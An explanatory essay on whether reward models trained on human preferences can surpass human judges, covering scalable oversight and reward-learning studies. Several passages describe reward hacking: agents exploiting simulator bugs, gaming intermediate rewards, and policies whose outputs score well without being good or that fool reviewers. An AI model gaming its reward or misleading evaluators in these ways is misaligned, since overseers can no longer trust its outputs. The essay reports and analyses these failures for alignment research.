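# Can reward models trained on human feedback exceed human judgement, and what limits them?

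## What a reward model is and what counts as beating human judgement

A reward model is a model trained to score the outputs of an AI system. People compare pairs of outputs, the reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and developers then train the AI system to produce outputs that score higher. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it did much to turn raw language models into usable assistants. Developers use it when nobody can write the goal down as a formula, such as summarising a document well or giving sound advice.

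Whether a system that learns what counts as good from people can become better than they are depends heavily on what "better" means. The judges are the people who supply the comparisons, and the policy is the system that produces the outputs. Target quality is what the designers want the score to measure, which may differ from what a judge picks in a particular comparison.

### Why some tasks need a learned reward

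In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards whatever brings more reward. Games have a built-in source of reward, such as the score in an Atari game or the result of a Go match. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that answering email, engineering software and running a business have no such source. The objective depends on the user's intentions, which the user may understand only implicitly.

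Designers can write a stand-in, but stand-ins have often failed. Translation researchers long relied on BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference translation. Leike and colleagues cite it among several measures that give degenerate results when a system optimises them directly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes similar cases from games, including agents that pile up intermediate rewards without reaching the goal and agents that quit early to escape a penalty.

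People could instead demonstrate the task and let the system imitate them. But imitation requires good demonstrations, and it is hard for the system to outperform the demonstrator. Imitation also assumes that people act the way they would like a machine to act, and Kaufmann and colleagues note that they often don't.

To give feedback, a judge need not be good at the task, only able to react to results. Leike and colleagues describe this as separating the "what" from the "how": the judge indicates which outcome is better, and the learning algorithm works out which earlier steps led to it. This separation gives rise to the hope that an agent can exceed people. They want to leave room for something like Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that no human would have recommended and that turned the game. They also want to rule out an agent that wins by exploiting a bug in its simulator. Both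 kinds of behaviour may look strange to an onlooker. The final result of a Go game can show that a strange move was good, but a hard-to-specify task has no such result, so the reward model has to use the judges' choices to distinguish brilliance from cheating.

### From two outputs to a trained policy

Suppose the task is to summarise a long article. The policy writes two summaries, A and B, and a judge reads both and picks one. Developers record only that choice, without a score or an explanation, and collect many thousands of such choices.

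The reward model, usually itself a language model adapted to output a single number, assigns each summary a score, r(A) and r(B). To connect scores with choices, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring A to B a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two responses have equal scores, the reward model predicts that judges will choose each half the time. If response A scores 1 point higher, the model predicts that they will choose A 73% of the time. This rises to 88% for a 2-point lead and 95% for a 3-point lead.

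Fitting a reward model means adjusting it to make the judges' choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the judge's choice. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the penalty is about 0.31 when the judge picks A and about 1.31 when the judge picks B. Less probable choices add larger penalties, so they have more influence on the scores. When judges split 73 to 27 in favour of A on pairs like this one, the total penalty is lowest at a gap of almost exactly 1.

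The formula depends only on differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so the scale has no natural point at which an output becomes acceptable. Differences also add up, so if A scores 1 point above B and B scores 1 point above C, the model predicts that people will choose A over C 88% of the time, even if nobody ever compared those two.

The size of the gap between two outputs' scores reflects how predictable the judges' choice is, not how much better one output is. A misspelt name in the first line that every judge notices can produce a wider gap than a serious factual error that half of them miss.

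The policy then writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. The reward model is needed partly because the policy produces too much for people to judge. Leike and colleagues note that an agent can take weeks of real-time play to learn an Atari game, and no judge can comment on every step. In their scheme, developers train the reward model and the policy at the same time, and judges keep giving feedback as the policy changes. Kaufmann and colleagues mention that learning the reward model separately from the policy also lets developers evaluate it in isolation, before any policy trains on it. Experiments on games and simulated robots in 2017, and on summaries in 2020, gave the method roughly its present shape.

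### Three human reference points

A claim that a model is "better than human" needs to specify which humans and which task. RLHF has at least three possible human standards: what people can produce themselves, what one judge can recognise when shown two outputs, and what a careful panel would conclude with time and information.

Writing a good answer, choosing the better of two answers, and catching the errors in them are different abilities, and a person can easily have one without the others. Suppose someone asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. A layperson probably cannot write a good answer but can often pick the more sensible of two, and may still miss that it gives a wrong dose. A few pharmacists with reference books and enough time would catch the error. A policy trained with a reward model based on the layperson's choices could therefore write far better answers than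 the layperson could, but keep getting doses wrong and still earn high scores.

Ajeya Cotra distinguished the first two of these standards in a 2021 proposal for research on models that outperform people at particular tasks. A system can beat its trainers' demonstrations or, more strictly, their evaluations. She counted the 2020 summaries as a success at beating demonstrations, but thought no published work had yet beaten evaluations. She also said explicitly that the comparison group matters. Giving better health advice than crowd workers is a real achievement, but a much smaller one than giving better advice than every doctor.

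The panel is the closest human approximation to target quality, though its members can all make the same mistake. It separates the mistakes a judge would retract on reflection from those that no amount of human reflection would fix. A reward model that removed only the first kind would beat the individual judge but might never beat the panel.

So the question of whether RLHF can exceed human judgement is really about three gaps, and they can move independently.

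The gap between production and recognition is the difference in quality between the best output a judge can pick out and the best output people can make. A model's outputs can be better than people's by up to this much without superhuman judgement anywhere in the process.

The gap between the judge and target quality is how often, and in what direction, the judge's choices differ from what the designers wanted.

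The gap between the reward model and the judge is unusual because it can be good or bad. Where the model's score disagrees with the judge, the model may have failed to learn what the judge cares about, or it may not have reproduced one of the judge's mistakes. The model outperforms human judgement only if enough of the disagreements are of the second kind.

### How anyone could tell that a model judges better than people

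Developers commonly evaluate a reward model by how often it agrees with human judges on comparisons held back from training. This can mislead when the question is whether the model exceeds human judgement, because a more accurate model can score lower than one that copies the judges' mistakes. Suppose the judges pick the truly better output 80% of the time. A model that copies them perfectly agrees with them on every pair and is right on 80%. A model that is right on 90% of pairs, with errors unrelated to theirs, agrees with them only 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 when both are right, plus 0.1 × 0.2 when both are wrong).

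In real data, human judges disagree at least this much. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites agreement between people of 66% and 63% on two widely used comparison datasets. Showing that a model outperforms human judgement therefore requires evidence other than the judges' own judgements, and researchers have found four sources of it.

#### Tasks with a hidden correct answer

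Researchers can give human judges and a reward model a task whose answer only the researchers know. LLMBar, a benchmark that Feng and colleagues use, contains an adversarial set of this kind, which pairs a correct response with an incorrect one written to be superficially appealing. Whoever picks the correct response more often is clearly the better judge of such pairs.

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) introduced BrainBench, a test that scores predictions against actual experimental outcomes. General language models beat the experts, and a version tuned on the neuroscience literature did better still. This makes it hard to argue that expert judgement is an upper limit for machines in general. But these models learned from scientific text, so the result leaves open whether a model trained on the experts' own choices would surpass them.

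The test is also limited because it requires an answer key, which hard-to-specify tasks lack. Researchers can simulate such tasks by withholding the key during training and using it only at the end. What they find for questions with a key may also hold for advice or essays, but the test doesn't show that, so it has to be argued separately.

#### Non-expert judges checked by experts

Cotra suggested "sandwiching" a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at the task and one more capable. The less capable group supervises the training, and the experts only check the result. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) tested this on two hard question-answering tasks. Non-experts talked with a language model to draw out its knowledge, which worked "imperfectly but surprisingly well" at producing good labels.

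*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same design to people who ask for software in everyday language and cannot reliably check the resulting code. It measures success by the gap between what their supervision achieves and what expert supervision would achieve.

To test whether a reward model beats human judgement, researchers can train it on non-experts' choices, then check whether the model or the non-experts agree with experts more often. If the model does, it has outperformed the judgement of those particular non-experts. This is probably the most direct test for hard-to-specify tasks, since it needs no answer key.

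Sandwiching cannot show that a model exceeds the best available experts, because the model loses marks when it is right and they are wrong. Cotra guessed that methods that work across several levels of human skill would also work slightly above the highest level. This is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

Another problem, raised in the discussion of her proposal, is that crowd workers and experts may disagree because they want different things. If they disagree about abortion, for example, a method that turns the workers' feedback into the experts' opinions would pass the test, but it is far from clear that it would have corrected any error. Sandwiching makes much more sense when the experts disagree with the workers because they know more.

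#### Later outcomes

Some judgements can later be checked against what happened. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could predict which of two competing research ideas from conference papers had performed better on a set of benchmarks. GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on 6,000 older pairs and given a tool for retrieving papers, was right on 77% of 1,585 test pairs, each of which included an idea published after the model's knowledge cut-off. Without the fine-tuning, its accuracy was close to chance.

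The comparison with people covered 45 pairs in natural language processing. Twenty-five researchers took part, five per topic, and spent about nine minutes on each prediction.

| Who predicted | Accuracy | Pairs right out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 48.9% | 22 |
| Best expert on each topic, picked afterwards | 60.0% | 27 |
| Fine-tuned system | 64.4% | 29 |

With so few pairs, each percentage has a standard error of about seven points. The lead over the majority is suggestive, and the lead over the best experts is two pairs. But the best experts have an unfair advantage, because Wen and colleagues selected them by their scores on the same test.

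Individual experts' predictions matched the panel's majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to the agreement among conference reviewers. Five people tossing coins would match their own majority about 69% of the time. Despite its apparent moderate agreement, the panel did no better than chance. The experts were hurried by the standard set out above, but their result is still a reason not to treat a panel's verdict as the truth.

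The study cannot show that human feedback would have produced the same system, because Wen and colleagues trained on outcomes, which carry information the experts never had. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) takes a similar approach, with 11,488 pairs labelled from benchmark leaderboards, so the same caveat applies.

Using outcomes as the standard also has problems. Outcomes arrive late, and each measures something specific that may be only part of what matters. Winning on more benchmarks, for example, is only part of what makes a research idea good. Some outcomes are never observed. If a court refuses bail because it expects a defendant to reoffend, nobody will find out whether that defendant would have.

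#### Consistency checks

Evaluators can catch a model contradicting itself even when no correct answers are available. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) formalises this approach. Evaluators choose questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, then test whether the model's answers are related in the same way. For example, a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it does not, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although the check cannot identify which.

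Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far above human level, sometimes evaluates equivalent positions differently. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling doesn't change who should win. In a test of 200,000 such positions, however, Leela's evaluation, which runs from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, moved by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. GPT-3.5-turbo was also inconsistent in bail decisions, where it was sometimes more likely to release a suspect if their record listed more crimes.

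The chess result shows that even an amateur can prove that a superhuman engine has blundered. But the engine still plays better than people do, so failing a consistency check does not mean that a model judges worse than people.

Passing a consistency check is even weaker evidence of good judgement. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, point out that a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes several checks perfectly. But across the language models they tested, more consistent forecasters tended to predict outcomes more accurately. For a check on conditional probabilities, the correlation was 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. For the simplest check, whether the chances of an event and of its negation add up to one, it was 0.60 on one set and −0.36 on the other. When they adjusted a forecaster to make it more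 consistent, it improved on the checks they had adjusted for but did not reliably become more accurate, so consistency seems to result from good judgement more than it causes it.

Newer work applies the idea to language models that grade answers. Feng and colleagues present each pair of answers in both orders and count how often the verdict fails to reverse. On their harder set, where a single model wrote all the answers to a question, the rate was 25.0% for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 43.6% for GPT-5-Chat, both models from 2025. For twenty graduate students, who judged a sample of questions, it was 33.2%. Different students saw the two orders of each pair, so the human rate includes ordinary disagreement between people. These rates therefore don't establish that Gemini-2.5-Pro is more consistent than a person, since a single student might well have had a lower rate. *When Consistency Does Not Mean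 Reliability* (2026) reports two model graders that repeated their own verdicts 97.3% and 92.3% of the time. It measures their agreement with human ratings separately, because a consistent grader can repeat the same mistake.

Some of these checks are uninformative for the reward models described above. If a model scores each output separately, its preference cannot change when the order of the outputs changes, and its rankings cannot be circular because they are rankings of numbers. Even an untrained model passes both checks. A more informative check would be to reword an answer without changing its meaning, or alter a detail that should not matter, and see whether the score changes.

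## Judging outputs is often easier than producing them

People can often recognise good work that they could not have produced, so a policy can exceed human performance through search. The policy generates many candidates, and people, or a reward model that copies their choices, pick the good ones.

### How far selection can go

Suppose a policy writes 16 answers to the same question, and their true quality follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. On average, the best of the 16 lies 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. (A standard deviation measures spread, and about two thirds of the answers lie within one standard deviation of the mean.)

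No real judge would find the best answer every time. Suppose the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.6 with true quality, where 0 would mean guesswork and 1 would mean perfect judgement. In units of standard deviations, each answer's quality then splits into two parts:

quality = 0.6 × score + 0.8 × remainder

The remainder is the part of an answer's quality that the judge's score doesn't capture. Its weight is 0.8 because the squares of the two weights, 0.36 and 0.64, must add up to 1. When the judge picks the highest-scoring of the 16 answers, that answer's score averages 1.77 and its remainder averages zero, so its quality averages 0.6 × 1.77, or about 1.06. An answer of that quality is better than roughly 85% of the candidates.

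In best-of-n sampling, a policy generates several answers and a judge, usually a reward model, picks the best one. The judge doesn't need to be especially good. If its scores have a correlation of 0.6 with the answers' true quality, it will pick the better of two random answers only about 70% of the time, but it can still select answers well above the policy's average.

Each extra answer helps less than the one before. With 1,000 answers instead of 16, the same judge's pick would average 1.94 standard deviations above the mean, which a perfect judge would reach with about 24 answers.

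Whether the selected answer beats human work depends on how good the policy's answers are on average. If the average answer is as good as a person's, choosing among 16 gives a result about one standard deviation better. If the average is two standard deviations worse than a person's, the selected answer is usually still worse. Reinforcement learning can improve on a single round of selection because it makes high-scoring kinds of output more common, so the next batch has a higher average. The gains last only while scores keep tracking quality, and a policy trained hard enough eventually produces outputs that score well without being good.

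### Early experiments on robots and games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents on tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but may be unable to demonstrate it. While their agent acted in a simulator, judges watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour and picked the clip they preferred from each pair. A reward model learned from these choices, and the agent trained on the model's latest scores. Most judges were contractors who had read one or two sentences about the task and took three to five seconds per comparison.

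To measure success, Christiano and colleagues chose tasks that already had a built-in reward and hid it from the agent. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons from simulated judges that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward, which guided the agent sooner.

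Human judges gave significantly better guidance than simulated judges on one task, which used a simulated robot called Ant. The humans had been told to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright. The true reward already included a similar bonus for staying upright, but it was simple and hand-written, and was less useful than the humans' choices.

Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 human comparisons. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human comparisons beat one trained with the same algorithm on the game's own score. An agent that starts by moving at random seldom overtakes a car, so the score gives it little to learn from, whereas the human judges rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Qbert, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In Space Invaders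 and Breakout, agents trained on comparisons from simulated judges with perfect knowledge of the score never did as well as an agent trained on the score directly. Each human-feedback result comes from a single training run, so the wins on Enduro and Ant are less certain than they look.

All of these experiments compare one training signal with another, and no human player takes part. The backflip experiment bears more directly on whether a policy can do what its judges cannot. Christiano and colleagues trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their own time. They only had to recognize a good backflip when they saw one. They had no formula for one, and it is hard to imagine anyone demonstrating one by steering the robot's joints.

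In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games using expert demonstrations and comparisons of clips. The agents beat a system trained only by imitation in seven games and reached strictly superhuman performance in two, without using the games' rewards. So a policy trained with a reward learned from comparisons can play much better than the people it first copied, at least in games where anyone can see who is doing well.

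### Summaries that people preferred to human ones

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to summarizing Reddit posts, a task with no built-in score. They used posts to which their posters had added a short summary. They collected almost 65,000 comparisons between summaries, fitted a reward model to them, and trained a policy on the model's scores.

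Judges preferred the summaries of a model trained only to imitate human-written summaries over the human-written ones 43% of the time. A model a tenth of that size, trained with human feedback, won 61% of its comparisons with the human summaries. A larger feedback-trained model, with 6.7 billion parameters, won about 65% even after a correction for its longer summaries.

So the policy outperformed the Reddit users who had summarised their own posts, but their summaries were a fairly weak baseline. Judges gave the top mark, 7 out of 7, to only 23% of them, compared with 45% of the larger policy's summaries. Human-written references can be even weaker. On a standard set of news articles, judges preferred the first three sentences of the article to the reference summary, which is one reason Stiennon and colleagues trained on Reddit instead. We don't know how the policy would have compared with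 careful professional editors.

The reward model was no better than a single judge when measured by agreement with human judges. On news summaries, a kind it had not trained on, the larger reward model agreed with the judges' choices 66.5% of the time, while judges agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. Agreement rates can fail to show that a model judges better than people, so these figures don't prove that the reward model's judgement was only human-level, but the policy's success doesn't require it to have been better than that.

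Judges still need to recognise what makes an output good. In an earlier project that Stiennon and colleagues describe, judges favoured summaries that copied heavily from the source, and they rated the resulting policy highly while the researchers rated it rather poorly. For the new project, the researchers trained the judges, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their choices. The judges agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The new policy was also better by the researchers' standards, though this was probably due in part to larger models.

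### Going beyond the best demonstration

In these experiments, judges kept comparing the policy's own outputs. A learned reward can also give high scores to behaviour better than anything in its training data.

Suppose people rank three recordings in which a robot runs 2, 4 and 6 metres. A reward of one point per metre reproduces their ranking. It also gives 12 points for a 12-metre run, which no recording shows. Imitating the recordings trains a system to run 6 metres at most, while maximising the reward trains it to run as far as it can.

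*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) introduced T-REX, a method that learns a reward from ranked demonstrations and then trains a policy on that reward. In two simulated locomotion tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper, its policies did significantly better than the demonstrations, for every set of demonstrations used.

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) introduced a follow-up method, D-REX, that needs no human rankings. It trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations, then adds increasing amounts of random noise to the policy's behaviour. Since more noise usually makes performance worse, D-REX ranks behaviour with less noise higher.

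The same work gives theoretical results on when a policy can beat its demonstrator. The basic argument for such a guarantee assumes that the learned reward misjudges any behaviour by at most ε. A policy that maximises this reward can then fall at most 2ε short of the true optimum, because the reward may overrate the behaviour it chose by ε and underrate the best behaviour by ε. If the demonstrator falls short of the optimum by more than 2ε, the policy must do better than the demonstrator. A poor demonstrator is therefore much easier to beat than a good one, so success with poor demonstrations is weak evidence that the method would also surpass experts.

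Extrapolation goes wrong when more than one explanation fits the ranking. Suppose the robots that ran further also leaned further forward. A reward for leaning fits the ranking as well as a reward for distance, and a policy trained on it will make the robot lean until it falls. Extrapolation also fails when a pattern holds only over the range that judges have seen. Someone who ranks three under-salted soups will put the saltiest first, and a policy trained on that ranking could add far too much salt.

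The reward model for summaries had a mild version of the first problem. When people improved a summary by shortening it, Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time. Longer summaries may often have been better in the training data, and the model seems to have rewarded length itself.

*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) raises further difficulties. T-REX depends on experts to rank the demonstrations. D-REX assumes that performance falls steadily as noise increases, which may not hold in more complex tasks. Both methods train the policy on a fixed reward, so nothing corrects the reward when the policy reaches situations the demonstrations never covered.

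New comparisons can correct a reward model's errors. Christiano and colleagues tested what happens without them by training a reward model for Pong only on clips collected at the start of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it could repeat the same rally forever. A judge shown that rally would probably have rated it poorly.

### Does human feedback impose a human ceiling?

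Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argued in a 2024 post that *RLHF is just barely RL*. He contrasts RLHF with the training of AlphaGo, which learned by playing whole games for the reward of winning and eventually surpassed the best human players. If AlphaGo had been trained with RLHF, people would have compared perhaps 100,000 pairs of board positions, and a reward model would have learned to imitate this "vibe check". He thinks the result would have been much weaker. He describes the reward model as a proxy for what looks good to people, which is different from solving the problem (quoted in Willison, 2024).

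Move 37 is an example of what such a system might miss. Karpathy mentions an estimate in *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT* (2026), a transcript of one of his lectures, that a human player would have made the move about one time in 10,000. One person reacting to the game thought it was a mistake. Judges who reacted that way would have trained a reward model to give the move a lower score.

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a more general version of the argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They object to "human prejudgement", in which an expert decides whether an action is good before seeing its consequences. They say this usually puts "an impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because an agent cannot discover better strategies that its judges underappreciate. They would rather reward agents for measured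 results, such as a language student's exam grades.

The limit in both arguments is real, but it is set by what judges can recognise, which can be well beyond what they can do. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scored positions using rules largely written by hand. Its programmers could not have beaten Kasparov, and their rules were surely cruder than his judgement, but the computer applied them to vastly more positions than any person could consider. The same approach did much worse in Go, where people found it far harder to write down what makes a position good. Karpathy's choice of Go therefore favours his argument, though people can compare Go positions that they couldn't score by formula.

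In the equation for the 16 answers, the ceiling blocks improvement in strengths that judges fail to notice. These belong to the remainder, which selection leaves at its average, while the strengths that judges do notice keep improving. A policy's summaries could become clearer and more complete than any person's, and so exceed the human level overall, while still containing an ordinary number of errors that nobody catches. Strengths that look like faults fare worse, because if judges mistake a brilliant move for a blunder, training pushes the policy away from it.

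How well people judge also depends on when they look. Someone who thinks Move 37 is a blunder may still see, 50 moves later, that AlphaGo is winning. If judges compare these later positions, the learning algorithm can credit the earlier move and make it more likely, even though the judges would have rejected it at the time. Silver and Sutton accept a version of this. They would let a person who has eaten a cake report whether it was tasty, but they object to an expert rating the recipe in advance. The ceiling they describe therefore comes as much from judging too early as from relying on human judges.

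A Go program can learn from who wins each game instead of from human feedback, but Karpathy himself asks how anyone could give an objective reward for summarising an article or telling a joke. His thought experiment shows how much a trustworthy result matters, but it doesn't provide one for the tasks that led developers to use human feedback. The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's bearish on reinforcement learning* reports that he has since become pessimistic about reinforcement learning for language models in general.

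### Is checking generally easier than doing?

The room for improvement depends on how much better people are at judging outputs than at producing them, and researchers disagree about how often that gap is large. In his 2022 essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike, who led the 2018 proposal for reward modelling, calls "evaluation is easier than generation" a very general principle that holds across many domains.

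Checking an answer is sometimes far easier than finding it. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers. Recovering the primes from their product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second.

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Wei, 2025) gives examples of how widely the gap between producing and checking varies. A website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, but a layperson can quickly tell whether it works. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can invent a diet in a sentence ("Eat only bison and broccoli"), but finding out whether it benefits people would take years. The last two examples are a little worrying, because essays and health advice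 are typical of tasks that are hard to specify.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks people greatly overestimate their ability to judge outputs. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he uses his keyboard, water bottle, carpet and fridge as examples. If he researched any one of them in depth, he says, he would usually find that it was bad in ways he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. Manufacturers have little reason to remove these flaws because buyers don't notice them. He expects people who delegate research to AI to have the same trouble, since they won't know what to pay attention to.

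Wentworth's example of a mediocre fridge fits the view that checking is easier than doing, because the buyer still gets a far better fridge than they could build. It also illustrates the limit of checking, since buyers' choices reward only the qualities they notice and the rest of the fridge stays mediocre. The example therefore undermines the stronger claim that checking is easy, which has to be true for people to rely on work they cannot redo.

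The distinction matters because training a policy on comparisons only requires judges to rank outputs better than chance, not to certify any output as correct. A rough ranking helps a lot with summaries, whose quality depends on many things that readers can see, but much less when one hidden fault determines whether an output is good. Wentworth gives the example of a client who may be unable to check a contractor's code for security holes. If two programs both run well and one has a hole that the client can't see, the client's preference between them isn't evidence of which is more secure, and comparing more candidates won't help. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike agrees that people are bad at finding every bug, and proposes that another model point out possible bugs for them to confirm.

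Computer science offers an even starker counterexample: it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine for every possible program whether it stops. A reviewer can avoid this problem by rejecting any program they can't follow and asking for a clearer one. Judges in RLHF can similarly prefer answers they can check. This protects them from some errors but also makes them reject good work they don't understand, so the best results possible with a cautious judge may be worse than with a trusting one.

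In the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one critic of Leike's approach argues that rewarding proposals for looking good to a reviewer also rewards proposals that fool the reviewer. An honest colleague's work can be easy to check even when work selected for passing the check is hard to judge. Everyday experience therefore probably leads people to underestimate how hard it will be to judge the outputs of a heavily trained policy.

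Under Wei's "verifier's law", how easily developers can train AI on a task depends on how easily they can verify solutions. On an ideal task, people agree on what makes a solution good, and they can check many solutions at once, quickly, with little noise and finely enough to tell better solutions from slightly worse ones. A human judge working alone meets few of these conditions on a task like summarising. A reward model meets several, because it can quickly score and rank thousands of outputs, but it cannot make people agree on what a good summary is. Whether it can ever judge better than the people who trained it depends on whether it can reduce the noise in their judgements.

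## How fitting a model removes random error from judgements

Long before RLHF, psychologists found that a formula fitted only to a person's judgements, without the correct answers, can be more accurate than the person. This happens because the formula removes the person's inconsistency from one case to the next.

### Clinicians and the formulas that copy them

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) compared judges with models fitted to their judgements on a problem in psychiatric diagnosis. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had each rated 861 patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, using each patient's 11 scores from the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed each patient as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic, so Goldberg could check the ratings against those diagnoses.

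For each clinician he fitted a linear formula, which multiplies each of the 11 scores by a weight and adds up the results. He chose the weights that came closest to reproducing that clinician's ratings, without using the diagnoses. He also averaged the 29 ratings of each patient to get a panel rating, and fitted a formula to the panel ratings in the same way.

| Source of the rating | Correlation with the diagnosis |
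|---|---|
| Typical clinician | 0.28 |
| Formula fitted to a typical clinician | 0.31 |
| Formula fitted to the panel | 0.33 |
| Panel of 29 clinicians | 0.35 |
| Most accurate clinician | 0.39 |
| Best linear formula, fitted to the diagnoses themselves | 0.46 |

The improvement from 0.28 to 0.31 is small but was fairly consistent, with 25 of the 29 clinicians less accurate than their own formulas. Goldberg also tested the formulas on new cases by fitting each one to a tenth of the profiles and applying it to the rest. The formula was more accurate than the clinician 72% of the time.

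His explanation is that a clinician "has his days". Boredom, fatigue and distraction can lead the same person to rate the same profile differently on Monday and Friday, and this variation can only lower accuracy. Fitting a model averages out the variation, because one unusually harsh rating barely changes the weights when hundreds of other ratings also count. Once the weights are fixed, the same profile always gets the same rating.

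### The lens model equation

A formula that copies a judge also loses something, because it cannot express everything the judge does. The lens model equation shows when the gain outweighs the loss. It uses two linear formulas based on the same information, one fitted to the judge's ratings and one fitted to the correct answers, and splits the judge's accuracy into two parts:

accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

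| Term | What it measures | Typical clinician | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | How closely the predictions of the judge's formula match those of the best formula | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Re | How well the best formula predicts the correct answers | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Rs | How well the judge's formula predicts the judge's own ratings | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| C | How far the judge's departures from one formula match the correct answers' departures from the other | 0.08 | 0.13 |

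The term before the plus sign is the accuracy that the judge gets from weighing the scores linearly, and the term after it is the accuracy that a linear formula misses. For example, a clinician may treat a high score on one scale as worrying only when another score is low. If such rules work, C is above zero.

For the typical clinician, the linear part is about 0.241 and the non-linear part about 0.045. (They add up to slightly more than the reported 0.28 because the terms are rounded averages over 29 people.) If the formula replaces the clinician, Rs becomes 1, since the formula predicts its own ratings perfectly, and the non-linear part disappears. This leaves an accuracy of G × Re, or 0.313. The replacement adds 0.072 through consistency and loses 0.045 of non-linear skill, so the formula's accuracy is 0.027 higher than the clinician's.

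A linear formula fitted to a person's judgements can be more accurate than the person, even when the correct rule is non-linear. Goldberg describes an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson in which people learned to judge objects by size, shape and colour, using a rule that was deliberately non-linear. After long training, one person's judgements had a correlation of 0.84 with the right answers. A linear formula fitted to those judgements had a correlation of 0.89.

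### Why the panel gained nothing, and why a gap remained

Averaging 29 ratings already removes most of the random variation, which is why Rs rises from 0.77 to 0.89. The clinicians largely share the variation that the panel's formula still misses, and some of it reflects real skill, so C rises too. Because little noise remains, replacing the panel with its formula mostly removes that skill, gaining only 0.036 through consistency and losing 0.053.

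Using the panel takes a lot of work, though, because every clinician has to rate every patient. A formula fitted to the panel's ratings is slightly less accurate than the panel but still more accurate than the typical clinician, and it can rate any number of new patients without more ratings from clinicians. Developers who use RLHF fit a reward model for much the same reason.

Consistency doesn't close the gap to 0.46. A formula that copies a judge can reach only G × Re, and G was well below 1 because the clinicians gave the 11 scores the wrong weights, which the formulas copied. Averaging should cancel each clinician's personal quirks, but it raised G only from 0.68 to 0.72, which suggests that the clinicians shared most of the misweighting. Neither averaging nor modelling removes shared errors. These errors also reduced accuracy quite a lot here, since a crude rule that adds three of the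 scores and subtracts two others reached 0.44.

No linear formula could exceed 0.46 using these scores. Doing better would require non-linear rules or more information about the patients.

### How often the copy beats the original

Psychologists call this technique bootstrapping. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) pooled 35 studies of it, covering 52 tasks that ranged from predicting bankruptcies to estimating marathon times. On average, the formula's correlation with the right answer was 0.07 higher than the judge's (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.13).

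The formulas did not always do better than people. Kaufmann and Wittmann count 42 tasks where they did, but the results they list, rounded to two decimal places, show 35 gains, six ties and 11 losses. The largest losses were in estimating patients' IQs from summaries of Rorschach inkblot tests, where the formulas' correlations were 0.14 and 0.17 below those of clinical experts and 0.19 below those of students. The formulas also did worse than polygraph interpreters and than managers predicting which life-insurance salesmen would succeed. They made no difference for weather forecasters predicting temperature and rain.

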